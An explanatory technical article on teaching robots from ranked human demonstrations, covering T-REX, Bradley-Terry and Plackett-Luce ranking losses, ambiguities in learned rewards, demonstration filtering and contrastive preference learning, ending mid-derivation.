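# Learning robot behaviour from ranked human preferences over demonstrations

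## What does it mean to teach a robot by ranking demonstrations?

To teach a robot by ranking demonstrations, a person orders several attempts at a task from worst to best. The person does not have to program the goal, score the attempts or perform the task well. A learning algorithm uses the order to estimate what the person wants, then trains the robot to do it, if possible better than in any of the attempts.

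Suppose a robot arm has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate, with a spatula lying nearby. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this task to test a learning method. Suppose also that we have four recordings of attempts, ordered from worst to best. In the first, the arm gets the spatula under the toast but drops the toast on the table. In the second, it grabs the toast with its gripper instead, which works but is unhygienic. In the third, it uses the spatula but leaves the toast hanging over the rim of the plate. In the fourth, the toast lands squarely on the plate, though the movement is jerky and takes half a minute. Most people could rank these quickly, even if they hesitated over the bottom two. It is much harder to write a formula that produces the same ranking from camera images and still gives sensible answers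 for attempts nobody has recorded.

A *state* is the situation at one instant, here the positions of the arm, the spatula and the toast. (The robot rarely has the full state; in the toast task it has two camera views.) An *action* is what the robot does next, here a velocity for each joint. Because velocities are real numbers and not choices from a short list, this is *continuous control*. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions taken, and a *segment* is a short piece of one. A *demonstration* is a trajectory, produced by a human or a robot, that someone shows to the learner or to the person doing the ranking. The *policy*, π, is the rule the robot uses to choose actions from what it observes.

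A *reward function* r attaches a number to each state or action, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the value of a policy is

J(π) = E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …],

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. *Reinforcement learning* is the search, largely by trial and error, for a policy with a high J. It needs someone to supply r, and for toast there is no obvious r to supply. A reward of 1 for toast on the plate leaves out hygiene and crumbs, and it stays at 0 through almost every early attempt.

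### Why copying is not enough

When there is no reward function, the usual approach is to imitate demonstrations. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrated action from each recorded state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* first looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be close to optimal, then trains a policy on that function with reinforcement learning.

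Both methods largely assume that the demonstrator is competent. A policy cloned from all four toast recordings will sometimes drop the toast, because the data includes dropping it. Inverse reinforcement learning has to find a reward function under which dropping the toast makes sense. Torne and colleagues report that cloning from demonstrations of mixed quality succeeded in 15% of trials on the physical toast task.

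A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate recorded chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The model had to favour its most probable moves instead of sampling moves as often as the players made them, which works much like a majority vote and cancels individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) finds that this works only if the teachers' errors are uncorrelated and the learner faces only situations included in the training data. Five people might meet the first condition if each fumbles the toast at a different moment, but not if they are all too slow, and a shared fault like that seems likely when everyone is steering the same awkward arm.

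With a ranking, a bad recording such as the dropped toast becomes evidence of what to avoid rather than a pattern to copy. A ranking also helps with a technical problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function that equals 0 everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal, because under it nothing is better than anything else, so inverse reinforcement learning needs extra assumptions to exclude it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations is enough to exclude it.

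A ranking can also help a robot learn to do better than the best demonstration. Suppose the four attempts took 60, 50, 40 and 30 seconds, from worst to best. A reward function that subtracts a little for every second reproduces the ranking. It also scores a 15-second attempt above all four, and reinforcement learning can be used to search for such an attempt even though nobody has recorded one. This extrapolation may be wrong, because the person may have ranked the attempts by neatness and the faster ones happened to be neater, and an arm moving very fast may throw the toast.

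### Kinds of feedback, and where the trajectories come from

A person can judge the attempts with a *full ranking* of them all, a *pairwise preference* between two, or a *numerical score* for one at a time. A full ranking of m demonstrations contains m(m − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, so four toast attempts yield six and twelve would yield 66. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note that scores imply a ranking and a ranking implies pairs, but nobody can recover the scores from the pairs. Enough pairs will rebuild the ranking if they do not contradict each other. Wirth and colleagues leave open whether people can reliably supply the extra information a ranking can contain.

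In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue for using scores. A comparison carries only one bit of information, which doesn't show how much better the preferred attempt was or whether either attempt was good. If the arm drops the toast in both attempts, the person watching can at most call them a tie. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 user study in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had reported nearly the reverse. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for continuous control.

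These findings conflict less than they seem to. The ratings Kharyal and colleagues mean are coarse classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", while absolute scores on a fine scale are harder to keep consistent over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues also found a difference unrelated to human effort. When a program supplied exact scores for simulated robots, fitting the reward function to those scores worked much worse than fitting it only to which clip had scored higher. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards.

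When luck, or anything else the learner cannot observe, affects the outcome, comparisons can favour the behaviour with the lower average score. Suppose a steady grip on the spatula always scores 6, while a risky grip scores 5 in 60% of attempts and 10 in the rest. The risky grip averages 7, but the steady grip wins 60% of the comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that comparison feedback leads to policies with a high median performance, which need not have a high average.

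Demonstrations can be converted into rankings. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train a reward function on demonstrations by treating each one as preferred to random behaviour. In practice, demonstrating and ranking differ in who produces the trajectories. In classic inverse reinforcement learning a person performs them, perhaps by guiding the arm by hand, whereas in most preference-based work the robot produces them and a person only watches.

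*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) stresses an advantage of using trajectories the robot generated itself, which is that the robot can certainly carry them out. It may not be able to copy a human demonstration, because a teacher's body and a robot's usually move differently. The teacher also does not need to know how to solve the task. But a robot that starts with a random policy does little worth ranking. Akrour and colleagues had to choose their first two policies for the variety of sensor readings they produced, so that the expert could tell them apart. Human demonstrations avoid this problem if the person can at least come close to completing the task.

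### Better than the demonstrator, and near-optimal

Papers in this field make two different claims about how well the trained robot does, and the two are easily confused. A policy is *better than the demonstrator* if it achieves a higher true return than the demonstrations. This can mean higher than their average or than the best of them, and a careful paper states which. A policy is *near-optimal* if its expected true return is within a stated margin of the best achievable policy's, regardless of how good the demonstrations were.

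Suppose the best achievable toast policy earns 95, a policy within 5 of that counts as near-optimal, and the four demonstrations earn 10, 20, 30 and 40. A trained policy that earns 30 beats their average of 25, but not the best of them. A policy that earns 50 beats all four but is still 45 short of the optimum, so it is not near-optimal. A policy can also be near-optimal without beating the demonstrator. If an expert's demonstrations earn 94, a policy that earns 91 is near-optimal but worse than the expert.

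Ratios can hide poor performance. Brown and colleagues report that their policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration, but twice a poor score may still be a poor score. On the Atari game Pong, where a perfect game scores 21, the best demonstration they used scored −6 and their trained policy averaged −2, so it was still losing on average.

The word "true" needs some care, because the difficulty is that nobody can write the reward function down. In simulated benchmarks, the experimenters do have a reward function, which they hide from the learner and use afterwards to grade the result. Where no such function exists, Christiano and colleagues state the goal in ordinary language and judge by eye how well the robot meets it. A person can tell this way that a robot has improved on its demonstrations, but it is much less clear how anyone would establish that it is within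 5% of the best possible performance.

### From swarm robots to neural networks

Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method originated in swarm robotics, where an engineer may know what the swarm should do without knowing what to reward in a single robot, and where simulators are too slow and inaccurate to rely on. In each round, the robot performs a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm fits a scoring function to the ranking. The robot then uses that function to search for the next policy to perform.

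To keep the scoring simple, the researchers grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each performance by μ, which lists the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum, w · μ. The algorithm searches for weights w that put each performance at least 1 point above every lower-ranked one, and is penalised where it cannot. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 performances on average, against 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences directly, with no learned score. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scored the policy's numerical parameters instead of its behaviour. The evidence is limited because the runs took place in a simulator and the "expert" was a rule that ranked a robot higher if it got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The proof of convergence applies to an artificial problem in which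 the robot moves left or right along a chain of states.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) made the loop active by having the algorithm choose each performance for how useful the expert's answer is likely to be. The expert says only whether the performance is better than the best so far. The algorithm takes the weightings that agree with all previous answers, splits them by the answer each implies for the next question, and favours a performance expected to lead to a good result whichever answer the expert gives. After about 15 answers, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had an expert trajectory from the start. The two test problems were small (driving a car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient), and a program again played the expert.

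Other researchers worked on the same problem in parallel. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) built a formal framework on a technique for ranking labels. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) learned policies with continuous actions from a few preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers first used comparisons to learn policies directly and later to learn reward functions.

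Christiano and colleagues extended reward learning to deep neural networks and to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, where earlier work had been limited to about four. Their system shows a person two clips of one to two seconds each and asks which is better. The robot practises using the current estimate of the reward while the person compares clips of that practice and the system refits the reward network to all the comparisons so far. Because the clips were short, the experiments took less than ten times as much human time as the earlier work on whole trajectories, despite using about a hundred times as many comparisons.

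On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Most of the labels came from contractors who did not know the algorithm and took three to five seconds per answer. Human answers were generally between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free answers from a program. They did better than the program's answers on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results are from single runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the tasks.

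The same paper has the field's best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour of human time. OpenAI, which did part of the work, reports in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot they trained with it did flip, but much less elegantly.

All of this requires a person to be available while the robot trains. Brown and colleagues removed that requirement in 2019. Their method, T-REX, fits a neural reward function to a ranking of at most a few dozen demonstrations, made before training, and needs no further human input. However, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in their 2017 experiments, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing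 points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The learned reward behind the T-REX policy that averaged −2 on Pong similarly favoured long games with no clear winner. This happened even though ranked demonstrations that span a range of skill should be better training data than clips of a policy that has just started learning.

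## How does a ranking become a training label?

Supervised learning needs labelled examples, but a ranking doesn't include reward values that a network could learn to predict. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced, converts the ranking into many pairs of trajectories, each labelled with which trajectory is better. The network only has to give the better trajectory in each pair a higher total reward.

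### From an ordered list to a classification problem

Each pair of demonstrations in the ranking makes one training example, with the two trajectories and a label for which is better. The 12 demonstrations that Brown and colleagues used for each Atari game therefore give 66 examples. The 66 labels are not independent, because the 11 between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55.

A person can rank 12 attempts without comparing all 66 pairs. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that building a full ranking naively takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of trajectories. Inserting each new attempt into the list so far, starting from the middle and halving the range each time, takes fewer comparisons. For 12 attempts, it takes at most 33 if the person's answers are consistent.

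The reward model is a neural network r̂ that takes one state and outputs one number. The algorithm sums the network's outputs over every state in a trajectory τ to get a predicted return R̂(τ). The T-REX network does not need actions as input, so a video can serve as a demonstration.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into a probability:

P(B is better than A) = exp R̂(B) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(B) − R̂(A)))).

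The right-hand side is the logistic function, and its value depends only on the difference between the two returns. It equals 0.5 when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as B's return increases relative to the other.

Using the sum of rewards as a segment's score assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum. This separate assumption is called the *partial-return model*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all recent work had made it. They propose an alternative, the regret model, in which people prefer the segment whose actions are closer to optimal.

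The last component is *cross-entropy* loss, which penalises wrong predictions. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the network predicts returns of 1, 2 and 4 for three demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

| Predicted returns | Difference | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
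| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total loss is about 0.49. All three predictions are correct, but the loss is still above zero because the model gives each correct order a probability below 1. If the network had scored the last pair backwards, with 4 for the worst demonstration and 1 for the best, the correct order would have a probability of 0.05 and the loss for that pair would be 3.05, about sixty times as large as it is now.

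Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. For each pair, a small increase in the gap between the returns lowers the loss at a rate equal to 1 minus the probability of the correct order. That rate is 0.27 for the first row of the table, 0.05 for the last, and 0.95 for the pair that the network ranks in the wrong order. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs that the network ranks wrongly or gives similar returns.

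Ties can also be turned into labels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, a blog post that explains T-REX, suggests a target of 0.5 for each trajectory when neither is clearly better. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the two predicted returns are equal.

### Scoring the whole order at once

The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice has a probability equal to the exponential of the chosen item's return divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the returns still available. For returns of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the whole order is

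e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹) × e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.84 × 0.73 ≈ 0.62,

and the loss is about 0.48. With only two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Multiplying the three probabilities in the table gives 0.61, close to the Plackett-Luce model's 0.62, but the two numbers describe different things. The pairwise method treats the ranking as three separate judgements, which can form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. With these returns, they would form a cycle about 6% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, and the Plackett-Luce model divides all of the probability among the six possible orders.

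Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both treatments converge on the true reward weights as the number of rankings grows, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people choose as Plackett-Luce describes. Under the same assumptions, the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has lower variance when there are many rankings, so it eventually needs fewer of them for the same accuracy. The analysis was meant for many short rankings, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice that people should not have to order more than about seven options. T-REX has a single longer ranking, so the result does not carry over directly.

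In practice, the difference between training on full rankings and training on pairs is hard to detect. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks, with a vision-language model ranking three, four or five camera images at a time. They fitted some reward networks to the full rankings and others to rankings split into pairs. They made nine comparisons, with five training runs on each side. Only one difference looked significant. On a button-pressing task with five images per ranking, the full rankings led to 26% success and the split ones to 7%. This difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

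Katkuri and colleagues still read the button-pressing result as a sign that the full ranking can help, which seems generous. On a drawer-opening task, also with five images, the split rankings did better, 89% to 81%. The runs varied so much that five of them could easily fail to show a moderate difference in either direction.

The computational argument for Plackett-Luce is more convincing for long lists. *HALO* (2025), which learns a reward function for robot navigation, ranks the available combinations of forward and turning speed at each moment. Ten speeds of each kind would make 100 combinations and 4,950 pairs per moment, whereas the Plackett-Luce formula treats the same ranking as 99 successive choices.

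### T-REX as an algorithm

T-REX uses the pairwise loss. Most of the rest of the method is designed to cope with having only a few dozen demonstrations, which is very little data for training a neural network.

1. Collect the demonstrations and rank them from worst to best.
2. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a segment of the same length from each.
3. Label the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
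4. Add up the network's outputs over each segment, compute the Bradley-Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss, and adjust the network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over thousands of pairs of segments. If using an ensemble, train several networks this way.
6. Freeze the reward model and train a policy on its output by reinforcement learning.

For simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from demonstrations that each lasted 1,000 steps. Twelve demonstrations of that length contain about 60 million possible pairs of segments from different demonstrations, so data may no longer seem scarce.

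But each segment gets its label from the demonstration it came from, without anyone judging the segment itself, so the label is sometimes wrong. In the toast example, step 2 might produce one segment from the worst attempt in which the spatula slides neatly under the toast, and one from the second-worst in which the gripper grabs it. Step 3 then wrongly labels the grab as better.

Training can still work despite such errors if segments from better demonstrations are better on average. The training data contains many similar segments with conflicting labels, and the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each kind of segment is labelled the winner. The network therefore partly learns how typical a state is of the better demonstrations, which is not quite the same as how good the state is. The neat slide will get a low reward if it appears mostly in failed attempts.

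On Atari, Brown and colleagues removed one source of bad labels by making sure the segment from the better game started no earlier than the segment from the worse one. Otherwise, the opening of a good game, where little has happened yet, could be labelled better than a late, eventful stretch of a bad game. They found this worked better than random cutting, and suggested it also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation of an open-source version, describes the same rule and a default of 6,000 short segments.

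Short segments do not always contain enough information. On the racing game Enduro, policies trained with them scored no points, so Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping one frame in every three to six.

The *ensemble* in step 5 guards against overfitting. For the walking robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks separately, each on its own random pairs. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so that no network would dominate just because its outputs were larger, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks that only one network has learned, but it cannot remove a mistake that all five share, such as a low reward for the neat slide.

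Steps 2 to 5 are supervised learning on a fixed set of labelled examples, so the robot doesn't need to run. Step 6 is reinforcement learning. The policy acts, and the frozen reward model scores the states it reaches, without any labels for correct actions. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 50 million frames on each Atari game. Other reinforcement learning algorithms would also work.

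The two stages also fail in different ways. A network can order every demonstration correctly and still give absurd rewards to states that none of them contains. This does no harm during the supervised stage, which uses only states from the demonstrations. In step 6, however, training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, and no new human labels correct the reward model.

*TROFI* (2025) trains a policy from recordings alone, without live practice. It starts with a large set of recordings, only some of which are ranked. It fits a reward function to the ranked ones with the T-REX loss, then uses that function to label every state in the full set with a reward.

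### What the labels leave undetermined

Even with perfect labels, many reward functions fit a ranking equally well. An all-zero reward fits worse, because it gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. For the three demonstrations in the table, its total loss is 2.08, compared with 0.49 for returns of 1, 2 and 4. Even returns of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would do slightly better than zeros, so training can lower the loss by moving away from zero as soon as the network can distinguish a better demonstration from a worse one.

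Learning a reward from rankings depends on having strict preferences. If the person calls every pair a tie, a reward of zero everywhere fits the rankings perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. Their demonstrations contain plenty of information about what to do, but a ranking method can't use it because there are no strict preferences between them.

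#### A constant added to every reward

When segments have equal length, adding a constant to the reward does not change the loss. If every state earns 5 more, two 50-step segments each gain 250, and the difference between their total rewards stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all attempts last the same time, but it can reverse the goal when an attempt can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 for every step until the robot reaches its destination, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. Equal-length comparisons cannot distinguish these two reward functions. Knox and colleagues report that learning under the partial-return model performed catastrophically in their grid-world tasks until they added a workaround.

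Comparing whole demonstrations of different lengths would help to settle the constant, but length itself then becomes a clue. For example, a fixed penalty per second is enough to reproduce the toast ranking. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, which presents a reward model for many kinds of robot, cut both videos in a comparison down to eight frames because they did not want the model to use length as a stand-in for quality.

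#### Which moment deserves the credit

The loss depends only on the sum of rewards in each segment, so a single label raises the reward of every state in the better segment by the same amount and lowers the reward of every state in the worse one. The network can learn which moments mattered only from many pairs that contain them in different combinations.

Suppose every recorded attempt that lifts the toast cleanly also puts it on the plate. These attempts get the same return whether the reward is 3 for lifting, 3 for placing, or 1 each for lifting, carrying and placing. The labels therefore cannot distinguish these three reward functions, but a policy trained on the first may learn to lift the toast and leave it in the air. More varied demonstrations, including some in which the arm lifts the toast and then stops, would distinguish them.

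Another ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with the same value in every starting state. Then replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

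where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential shaping*, and it works like an advance on wages. The robot gets part of its reward when it lifts the toast, and the same amount comes off later, either when the toast reaches the plate or when the arm drops it. Over a complete trajectory the extra terms cancel, apart from one that depends on the starting state and is the same for all. The ranking stays the same, and so does the optimal policy. What can change is how quickly reinforcement learning finds that policy, since an early payment is easier to discover than a late one.

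Skalse and colleagues also prove that comparing pieces of trajectories can remove both this ambiguity and the unknown constant. This requires unlimited comparisons between pieces of every length, with each piece judged on its own return and errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. T-REX compares pieces too, but it labels them using the ranking of the whole demonstrations, so the labels add no information about when the good part happened.

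#### How strong each preference is

If a person always picks the better option, their choices show only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. A reward function with the wrong value for the prize can therefore fit the labels perfectly and still lead the robot to the wrong decision.

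Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more errors on pairs with closer returns, so the error rate shows how close a pair is. If they choose B over A 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1, and if they do so 95% of the time, the returns differ by about 3. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of this sort contain strictly more information about the reward than perfect ones. Estimating the error rate requires many judgments of the same pair, or of very similar pairs, but a person who ranks 12 demonstrations once gives only one answer for each pair.

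A longer ranking gives some indication of how strongly one demonstration is preferred to another. If C ranks above B and B ranks above A, the gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between C and B or between B and A, which a comparison of C and A alone could not show. The ranking still doesn't determine the size of each gap.

Kim and colleagues construct worst-case examples in which some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. Yet under every reward function that best fits the ranking, the truly optimal policy scores lower than some other policy, by an amount that does not shrink. Their own method avoids this in the same examples, but it needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which people may find harder to supply than a ranking. The examples are artificial, so they do not show how often ranking methods fail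 like this in practice.

#### The scale of the reward

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves its optimal policy unchanged, because policies that earned more reward before still earn more. But the loss does depend on scale. If the predicted returns in the table were 10, 20 and 40, the total loss would drop from 0.49 to about 0.00005. When the labels are consistent and the network can reproduce them all, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its predicted returns. The final scale then depends on when training stops or on whatever else limits the weights.

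Contradictory labels limit how far apart training pushes the two segments' returns. If the better segment gets the winning label 90% of the time in some class of pairs, the loss is lowest when the returns differ by about 2.2. At 99%, the best difference is about 4.6. The scale of the learned reward therefore largely reflects how noisy the labels were. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse. To simulate a person with a realistic error rate, it rescales a known reward function until the Bradley-Terry model gives an average preference probability of 0.9.

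An arbitrary reward scale is awkward in step 6, because reinforcement learning algorithms have settings that suit rewards of a certain size. For Atari, Brown and colleagues passed each predicted reward through a logistic function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps training stable but can change which set of states earns more reward. For example, three states with rewards of 10, 0 and 0 have a higher total than three states with rewards of 1 each, but after squeezing, the totals are 2.0 and 2.2. Squeezing also makes every reward positive, which favours keeping a game going. Brown and colleagues attribute the long, indecisive Pong games to overfitting, but the positive rewards may have contributed.

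The learned reward's scale can even change which policy is optimal if the robot's objective includes other terms. For the walking robots, Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty for large joint torques. Doubling the learned reward would halve the relative weight of that penalty and permit more violent movement. Scale also matters for algorithms that add a bonus for varied actions, such as soft actor-critic, which Katkuri and colleagues used for their robot arm.

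Robometer takes its scale from a different kind of label, task progress. Liang and colleagues train the model to predict how much of the task is complete in an expert demonstration, using a target that rises steadily to 1 at the last frame. Failed attempts often have no sensible progress score, so the model learns from them mostly through comparisons with better attempts. Unlike T-REX, Robometer predicts the winner of a comparison without adding up rewards. A separate part of the network takes both videos as input and makes this prediction, so the comparisons influence the reward only through the layers shared with the progress prediction. The progress labels are flawed too, because they count a pause in an expert's movement as progress.

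## Can rankings train the policy directly, without a reward model?

Rankings can train a policy without a reward model, most simply by determining which demonstrations to copy. Another method, *contrastive preference learning* (CPL), replaces the predicted rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's action probabilities, so that supervised learning produces the policy in one stage. CPL takes less computation than learning a reward function and then running reinforcement learning, and it often performed better in its first tests. Its results have been weaker in later tests with noisier or fewer labels.

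### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

Given the four ranked toast attempts, we could discard the two worst and clone the other two. That would leave very little data. Larger collections contain hundreds of demonstrations by people of varying skill, but nobody wants to judge them all. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) train a network on a small labelled set and use it to sort the rest.

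The method cuts the labelled demonstrations into short segments. One network turns each segment into a short list of numbers, using the robot's observations and how far into the demonstration each one occurs. Timing is included because the same movement can be sensible early in a task and a sign of trouble later. A second network, the quality critic, learns to score segments from better demonstrations higher, using a pairwise loss like that of T-REX. The method then rates each new demonstration by the share of its segments that score well, and trains the policy on the top-rated ones with behaviour cloning. The critic is similar to a reward model, but it is used only to sort recordings, so there is no reinforcement learning step that could exploit its mistakes.

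The main test used 300 demonstrations from six human operators of a simulated arm fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each demonstration was labelled good, okay or bad. The critic learned from half of the operators and then picked 50 demonstrations from the other half.

| How the 50 demonstrations were chosen | Rated good | Success of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 20% |
| Adaptation of T-REX | 27 | 38% |
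| *Learning to Discern* | 39 | 44% |
| Using the true labels | 50 | 46% |

Compared with random selection, the method raised a physical arm's success rate from 50% to 80% at stacking and from 30% to 53% at lifting. The stacking result comes from ten trials, so the difference is three successes. The lifting result is harder to explain, because only 45% of the demonstrations it chose were good, against 33% of those chosen at random.

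Even a perfect critic can only filter the collection down to its best demonstrations, and a policy cloned from those succeeded less than half the time (last row of the table). Filtering also wastes data. As Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge, a poor demonstration may contain good segments, such as the neat slide of the spatula before the arm dropped the toast.

A gentler option is to keep every demonstration and copy the better ones more. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, fit a reward function to pairwise preferences and give each demonstration τ a weight proportional to

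exp(R̂(τ)/β),

where R̂(τ) is its predicted return and β controls how selective the weighting is. For predicted returns of 1, 2 and 4, setting β to 1 gives weights of 4%, 11% and 84%. Setting it to 3 gives 20%, 27% and 53%. If β is too small, the policy imitates one or two recordings and learns little else, and if it is too large, the bad demonstrations keep their influence.

The full method, PAIL, started from ten demonstrations and 60 preferences generated by a program that knew the true reward. On simulated walking and running robots, it beat the best original demonstration in 16 of 18 combinations of robot and dataset. In a test on a two-legged walker, weighting alone only brought the policy close to the best original demonstration. The policy did much better when PAIL also added the robot's own most promising new attempts to the demonstrations.

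PAIL also learns reward models, one from the preferences and another during imitation, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues avoid maximising the preference reward directly, with good reason, since it matched the true reward less closely outside the demonstrations. On the walker, its correlation with the true reward was 0.91 across the demonstrations, but only 0.65 and 0.70 across the practice data of two other algorithms. For a running robot, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.12 and 0.60. T-REX has the same risk because it maximises its learned reward directly.

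### Regret instead of reward

Removing the reward model requires another quantity that both explains the preferences and determines the policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses regret, following the model that Knox and colleagues proposed.

Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

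A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. *Regret* is the negative of the advantage, and measures how much expected reward the robot loses by taking an action, even if it acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its actions, with later ones discounted by γ.

The *regret model* keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each segment by its total advantage instead of its total reward:

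P(B is better than A) = logistic(Σ_B γᵗA\*(s, a) − Σ_A γᵗA\*(s, a)).

Hejna and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that earns a reward of 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else. In one segment it moves toward the goal without arriving, and in another it moves away. Both segments earn 0, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Most people would presumably choose the segment in which the robot moves toward the goal.

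The same tie occurs if the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Suppose it starts five steps away and there is no discounting, so V\* is −5. Two steps forward give a total reward of −2, and so do two steps back. But each step back has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The retreating segment has a total regret of 4 and the advancing one has none, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the advancing segment 98% of the time.

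### Putting the policy into the preference model

The obvious next step is to train a network to predict advantages and then choose the actions with the highest ones. This is awkward, because most functions a network might learn are not the optimal advantage of any reward function. Hejna and colleagues avoid the problem with a result from *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, in which the robot also earns a bonus for varied actions. At each step it receives

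r(s, a) − α log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. An unlikely action has a very negative logarithm, so it earns more.

With this bonus, the optimal policy no longer always takes the single best action. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α), and V\*(s) becomes the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

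π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / exp(V\*(s)/α) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s).

For example, if two actions have Q\* values of 2 and 1, and α is 1, then V\* is log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31, and the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. Their exponentials, 0.73 and 0.27, add up to 1 and are the optimal policy's probabilities for the two actions.

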